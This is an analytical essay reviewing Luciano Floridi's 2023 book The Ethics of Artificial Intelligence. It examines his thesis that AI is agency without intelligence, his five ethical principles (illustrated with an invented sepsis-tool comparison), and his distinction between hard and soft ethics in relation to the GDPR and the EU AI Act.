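# Luciano Floridi's The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence (2023): AI as agency without intelligence

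## What does the book mean by agency without intelligence, and does the claim hold?

*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* is a 2023 work of philosophy by Luciano Floridi, published by Oxford University Press. Floridi is the founding director of Yale University's Digital Ethics Center and previously taught at Oxford and Bologna. The book has 243 pages and two parts. "Understanding AI" covers the past, present and foreseeable future of artificial intelligence in three chapters. The ten chapters of "Evaluating AI" start with ethical principles and their relation to law, then cover algorithms, crime and climate change, and end with the United Nations' development goals.

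In the preface, Floridi describes the book as half of the fourth volume in a series on the philosophy of information, with the other half reserved for politics. The earlier volumes, from 2011, 2013 and 2019, covered information in relation to knowledge, ethics and logic. According to Floridi, chapters 3 to 12 draw on articles he and colleagues published between 2018 and 2021, so most of the book took shape before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. He later added three tests of ChatGPT to the chapter on AI's future.

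The book's unifying thesis is that AI is a new form of agency and not a form of intelligence. Floridi assumes this thesis when he later sets out his five ethical principles and his "soft ethics" for conduct beyond what the law requires. Critics have disputed both that AI is a form of agency and that it is not a form of intelligence.

### Two definitions

Floridi uses "agency" to mean the ability to interact with the world successfully, and learn from it, in pursuit of a goal. This doesn't require a mind. Intelligence is understanding, reasoning and grasping what things mean. People usually see the two together and infer one from the other, assuming, for example, that whoever plays chess well must be thinking. In the preface, Floridi gives the example of his phone, which plays chess better than anyone he knows but understands nothing about it. He calls this separation of successful action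 from intelligence a decoupling, or a divorce.

Floridi's notion of agency without a mind goes back to a 2004 paper he wrote with the computer scientist Jeff Sanders. Figà-Talamanca's *From AI to Octopi and Back* sets out the three tests for this kind of agency. An agent is interactive (it affects its environment and the environment affects it), autonomous (it can act without a direct prompt from outside) and adaptive (it changes its behaviour in response to earlier interactions). On Figà-Talamanca's reading, a self-driving car that learns of an obstacle and picks another route without consulting the driver passes all three. A sea wave, Floridi's own contrasting example, does not pass all three because it affects the world but cannot learn to do so better.

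### Dishwashers, chess and football

In a 2025 interview in Public Seminar, Floridi compared a person washing dishes by hand with a dishwasher. Both produce clean plates, and a visitor who sees only the plates cannot tell which did the work. Floridi concluded that an observer can learn "nothing, and I mean nothing" about the source or the process from the result. He thinks the same is true of a paragraph that a chatbot could have written as easily as a person.

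The dishwasher comparison shows that two different processes can produce the same result, but not that a particular system lacks understanding. We know that dishwashers understand nothing because engineers built them and can explain every part, not because of the results they produce.

A dishwasher can use a simple mechanism because its cabinet is sealed and its racks hold each plate at the right angle. Floridi uses the term enveloping for reshaping an environment so that machines can succeed in it without understanding it. He holds that enveloping made the divorce of agency and intelligence both possible and successful. Alessandro Blasimme, writing in a Syndicate symposium on the book, describes what enveloping involves across a society. Institutions collect the kind and quantity of data that AI systems need, sectors such as healthcare reorganise so that software can deliver services, and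 regulators adapt the rules so that people will accept automated decisions. Blasimme rightly focuses on Floridi's worry about whether these changes will serve people or merely use them.

In Chapter 3, Floridi also explains where enveloping works best, by comparing chess with football. The rules of chess are constitutive, meaning they create every possible move. Nobody could move a bishop before the rules existed. Massimo Durante, another contributor to the Syndicate symposium, notes that a cork can replace a missing knight, since only the rules define a piece. Football's rules are constraining. People could already kick balls before the rules made some kicks illegal, and the rules don't specify how to play.

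The difference matters because a program can play against itself where rules generate all the moves, producing as much data as it needs without any record of human games. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess this way. In a passage that Durante quotes, Floridi predicts that if people can turn an activity into a game, and the game into one with constitutive rules, then AI will become the best player on the planet. In health and economics, where the rules only constrain, he expects developers to keep needing records of what actually happened.

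Most of life resembles football, so Floridi adds a second route, translating difficult tasks into complex ones. A task is difficult if it takes skill and complex if it takes a lot of computation. Ironing a shirt takes few steps, but the cloth falls differently each time, so a robot holding an iron has to feel for creases and adjust. A laundry could instead stretch every shirt over a heated form of standard shape, with sensors for fabric, moisture and temperature. The control program would have more steps and do far more arithmetic than a person ironing by hand, but the job would no longer take dexterity. Floridi accepts that such a translation may increase complexity enormously, but thinks it is worthwhile as long as difficulty falls, because engineers can keep adding computing power but cannot easily add skill.

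### The 2023 editorial

Large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text to produce text, do not fit this picture comfortably. Conversation is closer to football than to chess, because grammar rules out some sentences but leaves the speaker to choose among the rest. The models learned mostly from what people had already written, yet they succeeded at conversation without anyone first turning it into a game.

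In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, a March 2023 editorial, Floridi applied the thesis to large language models. He wrote that they "do not think, reason or understand". In his account, more data, faster machines and better algorithms let them do statistically, by working on the form of texts, what people do by working with meaning. He thought they did more than "stochastic parrots", the phrase that the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues had coined in 2021 for systems that string words together by probability, because they restructure what they have absorbed into new text instead of repeating it. He compared the way they combine sources to that of a weak student who takes a little from each of a dozen recommended references and hands in a coherent essay without having understood much or added anything. He thought the best analogy was the trickster in Alessandro Manzoni's novel *The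 Betrothed*, who stuffs his mouth with tow and pulls out endless ribbon, much as the models take in vast quantities of data and produce what looks to people like information.

Floridi also explained why such a system counts as an agent. He required an agent to learn to do better, and ChatGPT met this condition because OpenAI had tuned it by reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards it receives.

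Floridi cited the models' failures as evidence that they had no understanding. They invented references, made plain factual errors, sometimes failed at "the most trivial logical inferences" and struggled with simple mathematics, including the stitch counts in a crochet pattern. When he asked ChatGPT for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter, it did not give the correct answer, Laura. He took the mistake to illustrate the limits of a mechanism that processes text statistically without understanding it, though he allowed that such errors tend to disappear soon after someone publishes them.

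They have disappeared on a scale that the editorial gave no reason to expect, and comparing AI to a student with a dozen borrowed references is no longer useful. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem of theoretical computer science. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving the hardest problems in a large and well-studied class. Computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the result that month in "The Mathocalypse", along with an OpenAI proof that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory. The proof of the conjecture came with a version for Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments line by line. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new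 construction.

This supports one part of Floridi's theory fairly well. Formal proof is like chess in that a checker's rules fix in advance which steps are legal, and a proof either passes or fails. Chapter 3 therefore gives a reason to expect AI to excel at formal proof if it excels at any intellectual work. But the explanation is incomplete, because the rules don't determine which of countless constructions is worth trying, and Moshkovitz was praising the choice of construction.

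### Could any performance count against the thesis?

Before these proofs appeared, Floridi had already argued that impressive performance need not show intelligence. In the Public Seminar interview he imagines a person and an AI system on opposite sides of a transparent screen, assembling a million-piece jigsaw. Raphael's *School of Athens* slowly appears on the person's side, and it seems that whoever is placing the pieces must know that blue is sky. But on the machine's side every piece is white. The system only tests which shapes fit, millions of times over, and the picture exists only for the human observer.

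The jigsaw example rests on an argument that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Searle imagined a person in a room who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese questions fluently by following rules for matching symbols. The person understands neither the questions nor the answers, so Searle concluded that manipulating symbols (syntax) is not enough for meaning (semantics). Floridi told his interviewers that the argument still holds and applies to every possible computer. He said that our age will be remembered for discovering how much syntax can do in tasks that people thought required semantics.

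On that view a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is one more thing that syntax turns out to be able to do, and so would be anything else a machine achieved. No performance could count against the thesis. This need not be a fault in a philosophical claim, but it does not sit well with the editorial, where performance counted in its favour. Write U for the hypothesis that a system understands, S for success on some test and F for failure. Probability theory requires that

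P(U) = P(U|S) × P(S) + P(U|F) × P(F).

If a failure lowers the probability of understanding, a success must raise it, because one's confidence before the test is a weighted average of the two levels it might take afterward. The rise may be tiny if success was likely even without understanding. But someone who counts the Laura mistake as evidence against understanding cannot treat a correct answer as no evidence at all. Floridi can drop the failures as evidence and rely on Searle alone, or keep them and count the proofs as evidence for understanding.

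Floridi rests his thesis entirely on Searle, which is a respectable choice but leaves it only as secure as Searle's argument. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes researchers as still deeply divided over whether such models understand language. The sceptics it cites include Stevan Harnad, who in 1990 compared a system of symbols defined only by other symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. In Floridi's favour, I think this comparison is closer to the real case than the jigsaw, since a dictionary at least records how words relate. The patterns in human writing reflect a good deal about the world people were writing about, whereas white jigsaw pieces carry no trace of the picture.

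Mathematics raises a further difficulty for the word "reasoning", which Floridi lists alongside understanding. Clean plates don't show how they were cleaned, but a proof consists of its steps, and a reader or a checker can confirm that each follows from those before it. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) finds in language models a "stochastic core" that gives only the appearance of abduction, which is inference to the best explanation. That description may fit a chatbot's plausible diagnosis, but it fits a machine-checked deduction less well, because the argument is actually valid. One can still deny that the system understood what the proof is about, but to deny that it produced reasoning, one has to define reasoning as requiring that understanding.

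### The objections to "without intelligence"

van Lier, a philosopher at the University of Konstanz, answered the editorial within the year in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, and rejected the description of language models as free of intelligence. One ground for rejecting it is that people supply the intelligence. They wrote the texts, designed the training and rated the answers, so what comes out is human understanding at one remove. This is a good objection to any suggestion that success has become possible with no intelligence anywhere in the story. It does less damage to the narrower claim that the system itself has none. A library also stores what its authors understood, and nobody credits the shelves.

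A more basic complaint is that Floridi defines intelligence in a way that machines cannot meet. Striano, in *Can artificial agents act?*, observes that whether solving problems is enough for intelligence, or understanding is also needed, probably depends on the definition one chooses. Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli make a similar point in their introduction to *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 collection in which Floridi defends his thesis. They write that AI systems uncontroversially have a form of intelligence if the word means a capacity for complex behaviour, but that the matter is far more controversial if it entails genuine understanding, perhaps even conscious thought.

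In the Public Seminar interview, Floridi says that he once counted more than twenty kinds of intelligence, and that what matters in comparing humans with machines is an ability all humans share, using language to make sense of the world and of themselves. But his list includes mathematical intelligence, and after October 2026 it is hard to see what more a system would have to do to qualify for that kind. Though much less striking, "without sense-making" would be a more defensible phrase than "without intelligence".

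### The objections to "agency"

Other critics accept that the systems lack minds and conclude that they are not agents. Wong (2025) objects that writers on artificial agents, including Floridi, give practical and ethical reasons for using the term but assume that artificial agency is possible. This is a little unfair to Floridi, who had published criteria for agency with Sanders two decades earlier, though those criteria may not be adequate.

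Figà-Talamanca tests Floridi's criteria for agency on the octopus. About three-fifths of the animal's nervous system lies in its arms. When an arm reaches for food, its own nerves determine where it bends, and a severed arm keeps its reflexes for up to three hours. An arm is therefore interactive, fairly autonomous and adaptive in how it controls movement. Yet people regard the octopus as a single agent rather than counting each arm separately. What an arm does makes sense only as part of what the octopus is doing, and Figà-Talamanca argues that an AI system likewise makes sense only as part of what its users, or the wider organisation around it, are doing. He would call the system a "responsive and contested scaffold": a piece of the environment that people act through and that reacts to them, but whose actions are hard to assign to an owner.

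I find this the most useful of the objections, because it shows that the three tests do not determine where one agent stops and another begins. It is also the most likely to weaken as AI improves, because the longer a system runs on its own, the less natural it is to describe it as somebody's limb. An arm serves the octopus from moment to moment, while companies now sell software that they say can work unsupervised for most of a day.

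Stricter definitions avoid that problem. Van Lier wants to reserve the word "agent", as philosophers of action do, for an entity that things can be "up to". *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros 2024, revised 2026) examines the architecture of systems like ChatGPT and argues that they are not agents. According to Figà-Talamanca, Barandiaran and other colleagues had proposed in 2009 that even a minimal agent must act on goals or norms that come from within itself. A bacterium does so when it swims towards food, but a language model pursues what its developers trained it to pursue and what its users ask for, however long it works without supervision.

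In these disputes, "agency" and "intelligence" each have a thin sense, which concerns behaviour, and a thick sense, which concerns a mind. Today's systems have both in the thin sense but, as Floridi and most of his critics would say, neither in the thick sense. "Agency without intelligence" is therefore true only if "agency" is thin and "intelligence" is thick, and Floridi needs to justify treating the two words differently.

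Floridi calls his answer the multiple realisability of agency, a phrase that appears in the subtitle of an article he published in 2025. A property is multiply realisable when different things can have it by different means, as both a sundial and a quartz watch tell the time. If agency is like that, human action, with its intentions and reasons, is only one form of agency, and critics who include intentions in the definition have mistaken that form for agency in general. The editorial had already given some support for this view. Floridi wrote that people have always lived among animal agents, and for most of history among gods, spirits and forces of nature that they also took for agents, but he has found sense-making only in humans. This precedent gives him grounds for the thin reading of "agency", but it does not show that intelligence can be realised in only one way. A critic could use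 the same animals to argue that it can be realised in several. Floridi is also working on another book, *Artificial Agency*, whose subtitle includes the phrase "a Post-AI Culture".

In a talk titled *Russell and Floridi on Artificial Intelligence and Agency*, Sven Nyholm, Floridi's opponent in the 2026 collection, recommends a definition of AI that leaves open whether the systems are agents in any significant sense. The common functional definition would do this by describing AI as technology that performs tasks for which people use their intelligence.

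Calling AI an agent affects who is blamed for what it does. Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, treat agency as a status that emerges from social interaction and can shift with the observer and the legal setting. They point out that a company gains when the public grants this status to its model, since accountability can then move from the company to an opaque network. Floridi opposes that outcome, and in the Public Seminar interview he objects that the firms behind AI answer only to markets. But anyone who calls a product an agent that understands nothing is describing something that acts but cannot be held responsible, and so has to say which people will be held responsible instead.

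## What are the five principles, and what can they decide?

Floridi includes the question of who is responsible for an AI system under explicability, the newest of the five ethical principles in Chapter 4. The other four come from medicine. The chapter reworks *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, a 2019 article by Floridi and Josh Cowls.

### How Floridi and Cowls made the framework

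By 2019 so many organisations had published principles for AI that Floridi and Cowls worried about a "market for principles", in which a company could pick whichever list suited it. They looked for a common core in six documents. Each was less than three years old, concerned AI's effect on society as a whole, and came from an authoritative body with at least national scope:

- the Asilomar AI Principles, from a January 2017 conference and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit
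- the Montreal Declaration for Responsible AI, from the University of Montreal (November 2017)
- the general principles in *Ethically Aligned Design*, from the engineers' association IEEE (second version, December 2017)
- a statement by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission (March 2018)
- five principles for an AI code, from a committee of the UK House of Lords (April 2018)
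- the tenets of the Partnership on AI, whose members include companies, academics and civil society groups (2018)

Floridi and Cowls counted 47 principles in the six documents, but the total depends on what they chose to count. They left out five of the 23 Asilomar principles because these concern the conduct of research, and they used only three of the Partnership's eight tenets. Asilomar still supplied 18 of the 47.

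Floridi and Cowls then compared the 47 principles with the four that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress made standard in bioethics: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. They think bioethics is the branch of applied ethics most like AI ethics, since it also deals with new kinds of agents, patients and environments. But all six documents also ask, in some form, that people be able to understand AI's decisions and hold someone accountable for them. Floridi and Cowls grouped these demands under a fifth principle, explicability.

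They call the overlap between the documents "impressive and reassuring", although the IEEE's list covers only three of the five headings and the Partnership's covers four. Broad headings also make agreement easy to find. Beneficence covers both the Montreal Declaration's concern for "all sentient creatures" and the House of Lords committee's concern for the benefit of humanity. The committee might therefore approve of an AI system that made intensive chicken farming cheaper, while the Montreal signatories might strongly object because of the harm to the chickens.

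### What each principle asks

Beneficence means doing good, which for Floridi and Cowls includes promoting well-being, preserving dignity and sustaining the planet. A developer has to be able to say who will be better off because the system exists.

Non-maleficence means doing no harm. It is a separate principle because a system can help many people and still leak their medical records. Five of the six documents mention privacy, and some warn of misuse or an arms race. Floridi and Cowls note that these warnings leave it unclear whether to restrain the people who build AI or the technology itself. Developers who follow the principle have to guard against both malicious users and unintended behaviour by the system.

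Autonomy is the most original of the reworked principles. In medicine it mostly protects a patient's right to choose a treatment. Floridi and Cowls apply it to the choice of who or what should decide, and call the result a "decide-to-delegate" model. People may hand a decision to a machine for a good reason, such as better results, but they keep the power to choose which decisions to hand over and to take any of them back. Their example is a pilot who can switch off the autopilot. The developer therefore has to build in an override, and the user has to stay competent enough to use it, because the switch is of little use to a pilot who has forgotten how to land.

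Justice covers sharing AI's benefits, avoiding unfair discrimination and protecting solidarity, for instance in health insurance. Developers have to look for bias in their training data. Those who deploy a system have to ask who its mistakes will affect.

Explicability combines intelligibility (how does it work?) with accountability (who is responsible for the way it works?). Floridi and Cowls argue that it enables the other four principles. We need to understand what a system is doing to tell whether it does good or harm, and we need to know how it would act in our place to delegate a decision to it sensibly. After a serious failure, we can't do justice without knowing why it happened and whom to hold accountable.

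The need for explicability is greater if AI is agency without intelligence. Bioethics could leave this principle unstated because its agents were doctors, who can give reasons for their decisions and take the blame for them. On Floridi's view, an AI system has a mechanism but no reasons to give, so people have to find out how the mechanism works and one of them has to accept responsibility for what the system does.

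### An invented example: two hospital tools

Suppose a hospital wants software to warn of sepsis, a reaction to infection that kills quickly if untreated. Tool A is a neural network whose warnings nobody can explain. Tool B adds up a score from six readings, such as temperature and blood pressure, and displays the sum. They raise equally many false alarms. In a trial on 1,200 patients who had sepsis, they found these numbers:

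| Patients | With sepsis | Found by A | Found by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority ethnic group | 1,000 | 970 | 900 |
| Minority ethnic group | 200 | 170 | 180 |
| Total | 1,200 | 1,140 | 1,080 |

Beneficence favours A, which finds 60 more patients. Non-maleficence is harder to apply, because B misses more people today, but A could begin to fail if the hospital changes its laboratory equipment, and the staff may not notice until patients have died. Autonomy favours B, because a doctor who can see the score has a basis for disagreeing with it. Yet Floridi and Cowls accept efficacy as a reason to delegate, so the hospital could still choose A if doctors remained free to overrule it. Justice counts against A, which finds ten fewer patients in the minority group. On explicability, B is plainly more intelligible, though the hospital could name someone to answer for either tool.

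Floridi and Cowls do not rank or weight the principles. Without a ranking or weights, one option clearly beats another only if it is at least as good on all five principles and better on at least one. The hospital could reject a third tool that was as opaque as A and found fewer patients than B in both groups, but it cannot choose between A and B in this way. The principles do give it a reason to break the trial results down by ethnic group, which a buyer interested only in the total would not have done.

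The example also raises a doubt about whether the other principles depend on explicability. The hospital discovered the injustice by counting patients, without examining how A works. Doctors have long prescribed drugs that worked in trials before anyone understood how. Intelligibility matters more when conditions change and past results no longer predict future ones. But if it matters only because it serves the other principles, a hospital that has secured those by testing should not count A's opacity as a further fault. Floridi and Cowls list explicability beside the other four principles and also describe it as their enabler, which leaves open whether opacity is a fault in itself.

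Bioethics has procedures for such conflicts. *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* (2024) describes two, specification and balancing. Specification makes a principle more precise for a type of case, while balancing has to meet six conditions. One of Beauchamp and Childress's conditions is that no morally preferable alternative exists. The hospital would therefore have to consider running both tools and examining every patient that either one flags, although this would cause more false alarms. It could also rule out A by specifying justice to mean that no group may fare worse than under the simpler tool, but the hospital would then be making the decisive moral judgement itself.

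### Does AI need its own principle of explicability?

The philosopher Scott Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, thinks the fifth principle is a mistake. He expects his daughter to explain herself when she hits her brother, but not when she suddenly starts dancing. He argues that decisions need explaining when they can do harm, whoever or whatever makes them. Requiring explanations from AI in general would, he thinks, rule out useful systems, such as software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. By the figures he cites, the software was 93% accurate, against 73% for human operators, and on average 30 seconds faster. He argues that it can do no harm, since a missed case leaves the caller no worse off than before. But in a footnote he records the concern that operators may start to take the lack of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong. Doctors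 could do the same with tool A.

*AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018), an earlier statement of the five principles, had already limited the demand for explicability to systems that make "socially significant decisions". Robbins answers that once we have listed those decisions, the principle no longer has anything to do with AI. He is largely right about intelligibility, but accountability is different because, unlike software, a loan officer who refuses an applicant has a job to lose.

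Robbins also sees a catch-22. He argues that to judge whether an explanation is acceptable, someone must already know which considerations are acceptable. In that case, a programmer could write those considerations into ordinary software, and nobody would need machine learning. But knowing which considerations are acceptable may not be enough to write the software, because the programmer also needs to know how to weigh them. A doctor may know that blood pressure bears on sepsis and that the patient's bed number doesn't, without knowing how much weight to give blood pressure in a 70-year-old with kidney disease. Machine learning can supply the weight, and an explanation can reveal that the system has been relying on the bed number.

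That helps only if the explanation is true. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, discuss algorithms that explain an opaque model by approximating it after the fact. Critics dismiss this as rationalisation. If the critics are right, the hospital could not make A explicable by attaching such an algorithm. In the wider dispute, Buijsman (2026) takes the opposite side from Robbins in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*.

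### How far do the lists agree?

Six documents are a small sample. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) surveyed 84 sets of guidelines, including all six, and sorted their contents into eleven principles. None of the eleven appeared in all 84 sets. The table matches Floridi's five principles with the nearest of the eleven.

| Floridi's principle | Nearest categories in Jobin and colleagues | Documents out of 84 |
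|---|---|---|
| Explicability | Transparency; responsibility | 73; 60 |
| Justice | Justice and fairness | 68 |
| Non-maleficence | Non-maleficence; privacy | 60; 47 |
| Beneficence | Beneficence | 41 |
| Autonomy | Freedom and autonomy | 34 |

The survey supports adding explicability more strongly than it supports beneficence and autonomy, two of the principles borrowed from medicine. Transparency was the most common principle, while beneficence and autonomy each appeared in fewer than half of the documents.

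Guidelines that used the same words also disagreed about what to do. To promote transparency, some recommended that companies disclose source code, and others that they disclose how data is used or what a system's limits are. Data protection offices and non-profits tended to propose audits, while companies preferred technical solutions. Jobin and colleagues also found that some measures conflict. For example, collecting larger and more varied datasets to reduce bias makes it harder for individuals to control their own data. They concluded that the guidelines left it unclear which principles should take priority and how to resolve conflicts between them.

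The agreement was not global either. The United States and the United Kingdom produced more than a third of the documents, and no African or South American country had issued one of its own. Floridi and Cowls acknowledge the same bias in their sample, which came from Western democracies or international initiatives, and say the framework would benefit from other perspectives. *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics* argues that the method itself reduces AI ethics to the analysis of lists.

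### Principles without a profession

Even perfect agreement on the principles might change little. Mittelstadt (2019) argues in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that medicine could apply its principles because it had four things that AI development lacks.

Doctors share the aim of promoting the patient's health and have a duty to put the patient's interests first, while a private developer's main duty is to shareholders. Medicine also has a long professional history in which scandals led to reform. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. Medicine has tested ways of turning principles into practice, including ethics committees and precedents, so clinicians seldom need to reason directly from "beneficence". A doctor may lose the licence to practise for misconduct, whereas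 a programmer expelled from a professional association can usually keep working.

Mittelstadt cites older but directly relevant evidence. One study found that the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a leading professional body, had little effect on the everyday decisions of software engineers and students. A meta-analysis of research on codes in general found that merely having a code had no discernible effect. Codes made a difference only where organisations built them into their culture and enforced them.

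This argument is stronger for some uses of AI than for others. The sepsis tool would be used in a hospital, which has licensed staff with duties to patients and an ethics committee, even if the tool's developer had none of these. A company that sells a chatbot directly to the public has no such profession between it and the user. Mittelstadt allows that principles could succeed if regulation created comparable duties, and he suggests licensing the developers of high-risk systems.

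Floridi has conceded much of this. He, Jessica Morley and two others accepted in *From What to How* (2019) that agreed principles do not yet change how people design algorithms, but defended them as a shared foundation and a benchmark for judging what developers deliver. Morley, Elhalal, Floridi and colleagues reported in *Ethics as a service* (2021) that almost all the tools for translating principles into practice were either so flexible that companies could use them for show or too strict to suit the context. They still held that developers need both the principles and the tools.

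Alexander Kriebitz and Christoph Lütge raised this vagueness in the Syndicate symposium on the book, complaining that AI ethics had often failed to say what fairness or the prevention of harm would mean in a given setting. Floridi's reply to another contributor suggests an answer. He cites Ronald Dworkin's distinction between rules, which either apply or don't, and principles, which have weight, and recommends adjusting principles and particular judgements to each other until they cohere. This is a reasonable account of how a hospital committee might deliberate, but two committees could follow it conscientiously and still buy different tools.

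*Three Kinds of AI Ethics (2025)* calls the usual complaints about the abstraction and implementation of principles unfair, because much of the work on them is part of a community's effort to bring AI and ethics closer together. That is a fair reason to publish principles, but not to rely on them. According to *Technology as uncharted territory (2024)*, many AI ethicists agreed by the end of 2024 that focusing on high-level principles had been insufficient at best.

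Recent work suggests that ignorance of the principles is no longer the main obstacle. *(No) Separation of Concerns (2026)* describes software practitioners as generally familiar with ethical principles but struggling to apply them, and notes that people are unsure which principle takes precedence when principles conflict. It does not measure how the principles have affected finished software. Together with the earlier findings on enforcement, it suggests that a hospital would gain more from an ethics committee with the power to refuse tool A than from a longer list of principles.

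## How does the book connect ethics to European law?

An ethics committee can refuse a tool only if it has the authority to do so, and outside professions like medicine that authority usually has to come from a law. In Chapter 6, Floridi divides ethics into a part that helps make the law and a part that applies to people who already obey it.

### Hard and soft ethics

Hard ethics is moral reasoning about what the law should be. It can create or challenge legislation, and sometimes it justifies or even requires breaking the law. In *Soft Ethics and the Governance of the Digital*, Floridi (2018) gives the example of Rosa Parks, who refused to give up her bus seat to a white passenger. Soft ethics covers the same values and duties but takes the law as given and concerns what people should do beyond complying with it, so it never requires anything illegal.

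That restriction makes sense only where the law is decent. A company in apartheid South Africa that stayed within the law would have had to go along with segregation, however well it otherwise treated its black staff. Floridi therefore makes human rights a second boundary of soft ethics, alongside the law, and thinks relying on soft ethics in China, North Korea or Russia would be a mistake. In a companion article, Floridi wrote that it is "really within the European Union" that organisations can currently practise soft ethics.

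Floridi's geographical division is too neat, because whether soft ethics is enough depends more on the particular law than on the place. One of his own examples of a law that called for hard ethics is Ireland's abortion law, which voters changed in a 2018 referendum. Ireland had by then been a member of the European Union for decades.

### A sleep app under privacy law

Floridi tests his distinction on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and suspects that if it fails there, it will fail everywhere. The GDPR has 99 binding articles and 173 non-binding recitals that explain the reasons for the articles.

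Suppose a company sells an app that records how people sleep. If the records reveal something about a user's health, the company will normally need the user's explicit consent. It also has to say what it will use the data for, collect no more than it needs for that purpose, and let users withdraw their consent. The company could do all this and still show advertisements for sleep remedies to someone lying awake at three in the morning. Soft ethics is about whether it should, and also about what good the company is failing to do. For instance, the company might invite users to share their records with insomnia researchers, which the GDPR does not require.

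Floridi also thinks soft ethics can help people interpret the law. The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, and under Recital 42 it isn't if a person cannot refuse without detriment. If an employer pays a bonus to night-shift workers who share their sleep records, whether missing the bonus counts as a detriment is partly a moral question. Floridi would answer it with an ethical framework that fits the values behind the law.

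This is sensible, but it fits badly with his description of soft ethics as "post-compliance". If ethics helps settle what the law requires, some ethical reasoning has to come before anyone can tell whether the employer has complied.

### Two objections from the symposium

Kriebitz and Lütge make a broader version of this complaint in the Syndicate symposium. They want ethics to start with "pre-compliance", identifying what is morally important about a system, and then to help companies choose the safeguards the law requires.

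Kriebitz and Lütge also argue that AI law has a second source, fundamental rights, which does not fit neatly into hard or soft ethics. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights lists interests such as privacy and non-discrimination, which helps lawmakers decide which uses of AI are dangerous. These rights bind states directly but don't by themselves bind companies. Kriebitz and Lütge suggest that a company's obligations depend on its leverage. For example, a small firm that uses someone else's chatbot can do less about its effects than the developer can.

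Floridi agreed with most of this. He replied that he had never meant that all of ethics comes after compliance, and that the distinction is helpful only when laws are in place. That answers the objection, but it also makes the distinction more modest. A company can learn from it that its duties don't end with the law, but not much about what those duties are.

Ugo Pagallo, a legal scholar, objects that the book models soft ethics loosely on soft law but overlooks soft law itself. Soft law consists of guidelines, recommendations and opinions from public authorities, which complement binding legislation. The omission matters for the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, the European Commission points developers of general-purpose models to a Code of Practice as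 a practical way to comply. But only a harmonised standard would give them a legal presumption that they had complied. Following the code therefore falls between obeying the law and going beyond it. Pagallo therefore wants to measure degrees of compliance instead of asking whether a company complies.

In his reply Floridi welcomed the idea and called for studies comparing how well soft and hard law work. But he also described hard ethics as seeking "immutable principles and moral absolutes", which is not how the book distinguishes it from soft ethics. Campaigners for net neutrality, another of his examples, were doing hard ethics in the book's sense because they wanted to change the law, whether or not they regarded net neutrality as an absolute.

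### Five risks

Duties that nobody enforces are easy to fake or avoid. Greco (2022), in *A trustworthy AI for a human governance*, a review of the Italian edition, lists the five risks that Floridi discusses in Chapter 5:

- Ethics shopping is picking whichever principles justify what an organisation already does.
- Ethics bluewashing is making misleading claims or taking superficial measures in order to look more ethical than one is.
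- Ethics lobbying is using talk of ethics to delay, weaken or avoid good and necessary legislation.
- Ethics dumping is moving research or products that would be unacceptable at home to places with weaker protection.
- Ethics shirking is doing less ethical work wherever it seems to bring less return.

### Underuse

Floridi worries as much about missed good uses of AI as about bad uses. He writes that "fear, ignorance, misplaced concerns, or excessive reaction" may lead a society to underuse AI. For example, the owner of the sleep app may be so nervous about the GDPR that it never offers to share anything with researchers, even with users' consent.

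Pagallo praises this part of the book and estimates that underusing technology in healthcare may cost Italy between 1% and 2% of its GDP. That is a very large claim, since Italy spends only around 9% of GDP on public health. He also cites an American study that put the opportunity costs of outpatient care at about 15%. But that study measured the value of the time patients spend travelling, waiting and being seen, and it's unclear how much of that time AI could save. So although underuse has a real cost, these figures don't establish how large it is.

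### From AI4People to the AI Act

Floridi had a direct route into European policy as chair of the scientific committee of AI4People, a forum that spent a year on the foundations of a "good AI society". Its 2018 report contained the five principles and 20 recommendations, which Chapter 10 reworks. The recommendations aim to prevent both misuse and underuse of AI. They include ways of auditing AI systems, agreed measures of trustworthiness, an EU oversight agency and special zones for testing AI.

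In the same year the Commission appointed Floridi to its 52-member High-Level Expert Group on AI. The group's draft guidelines of December 2018 cited AI4People's work and adopted its five principles. The final version, in April 2019, dropped beneficence as a separate principle and kept the other four: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The guidelines then set out seven practical requirements, such as human oversight and transparency.

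The group's ethics also appear in the AI Act of 2024, most clearly in Recital 27, which is not legally binding. The recital names the guidelines, lists their seven requirements and recommends them as a basis for voluntary codes of conduct.

Other similarities are weaker evidence of influence. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which resembles Floridi's view that people should be able to take back a decision they have delegated. But the GDPR, which the EU adopted in 2016, already gave people a right to human intervention in some automated decisions. The Act's regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test systems under supervision, resemble AI4People's special zones, though financial regulators were running sandboxes before AI4People existed.

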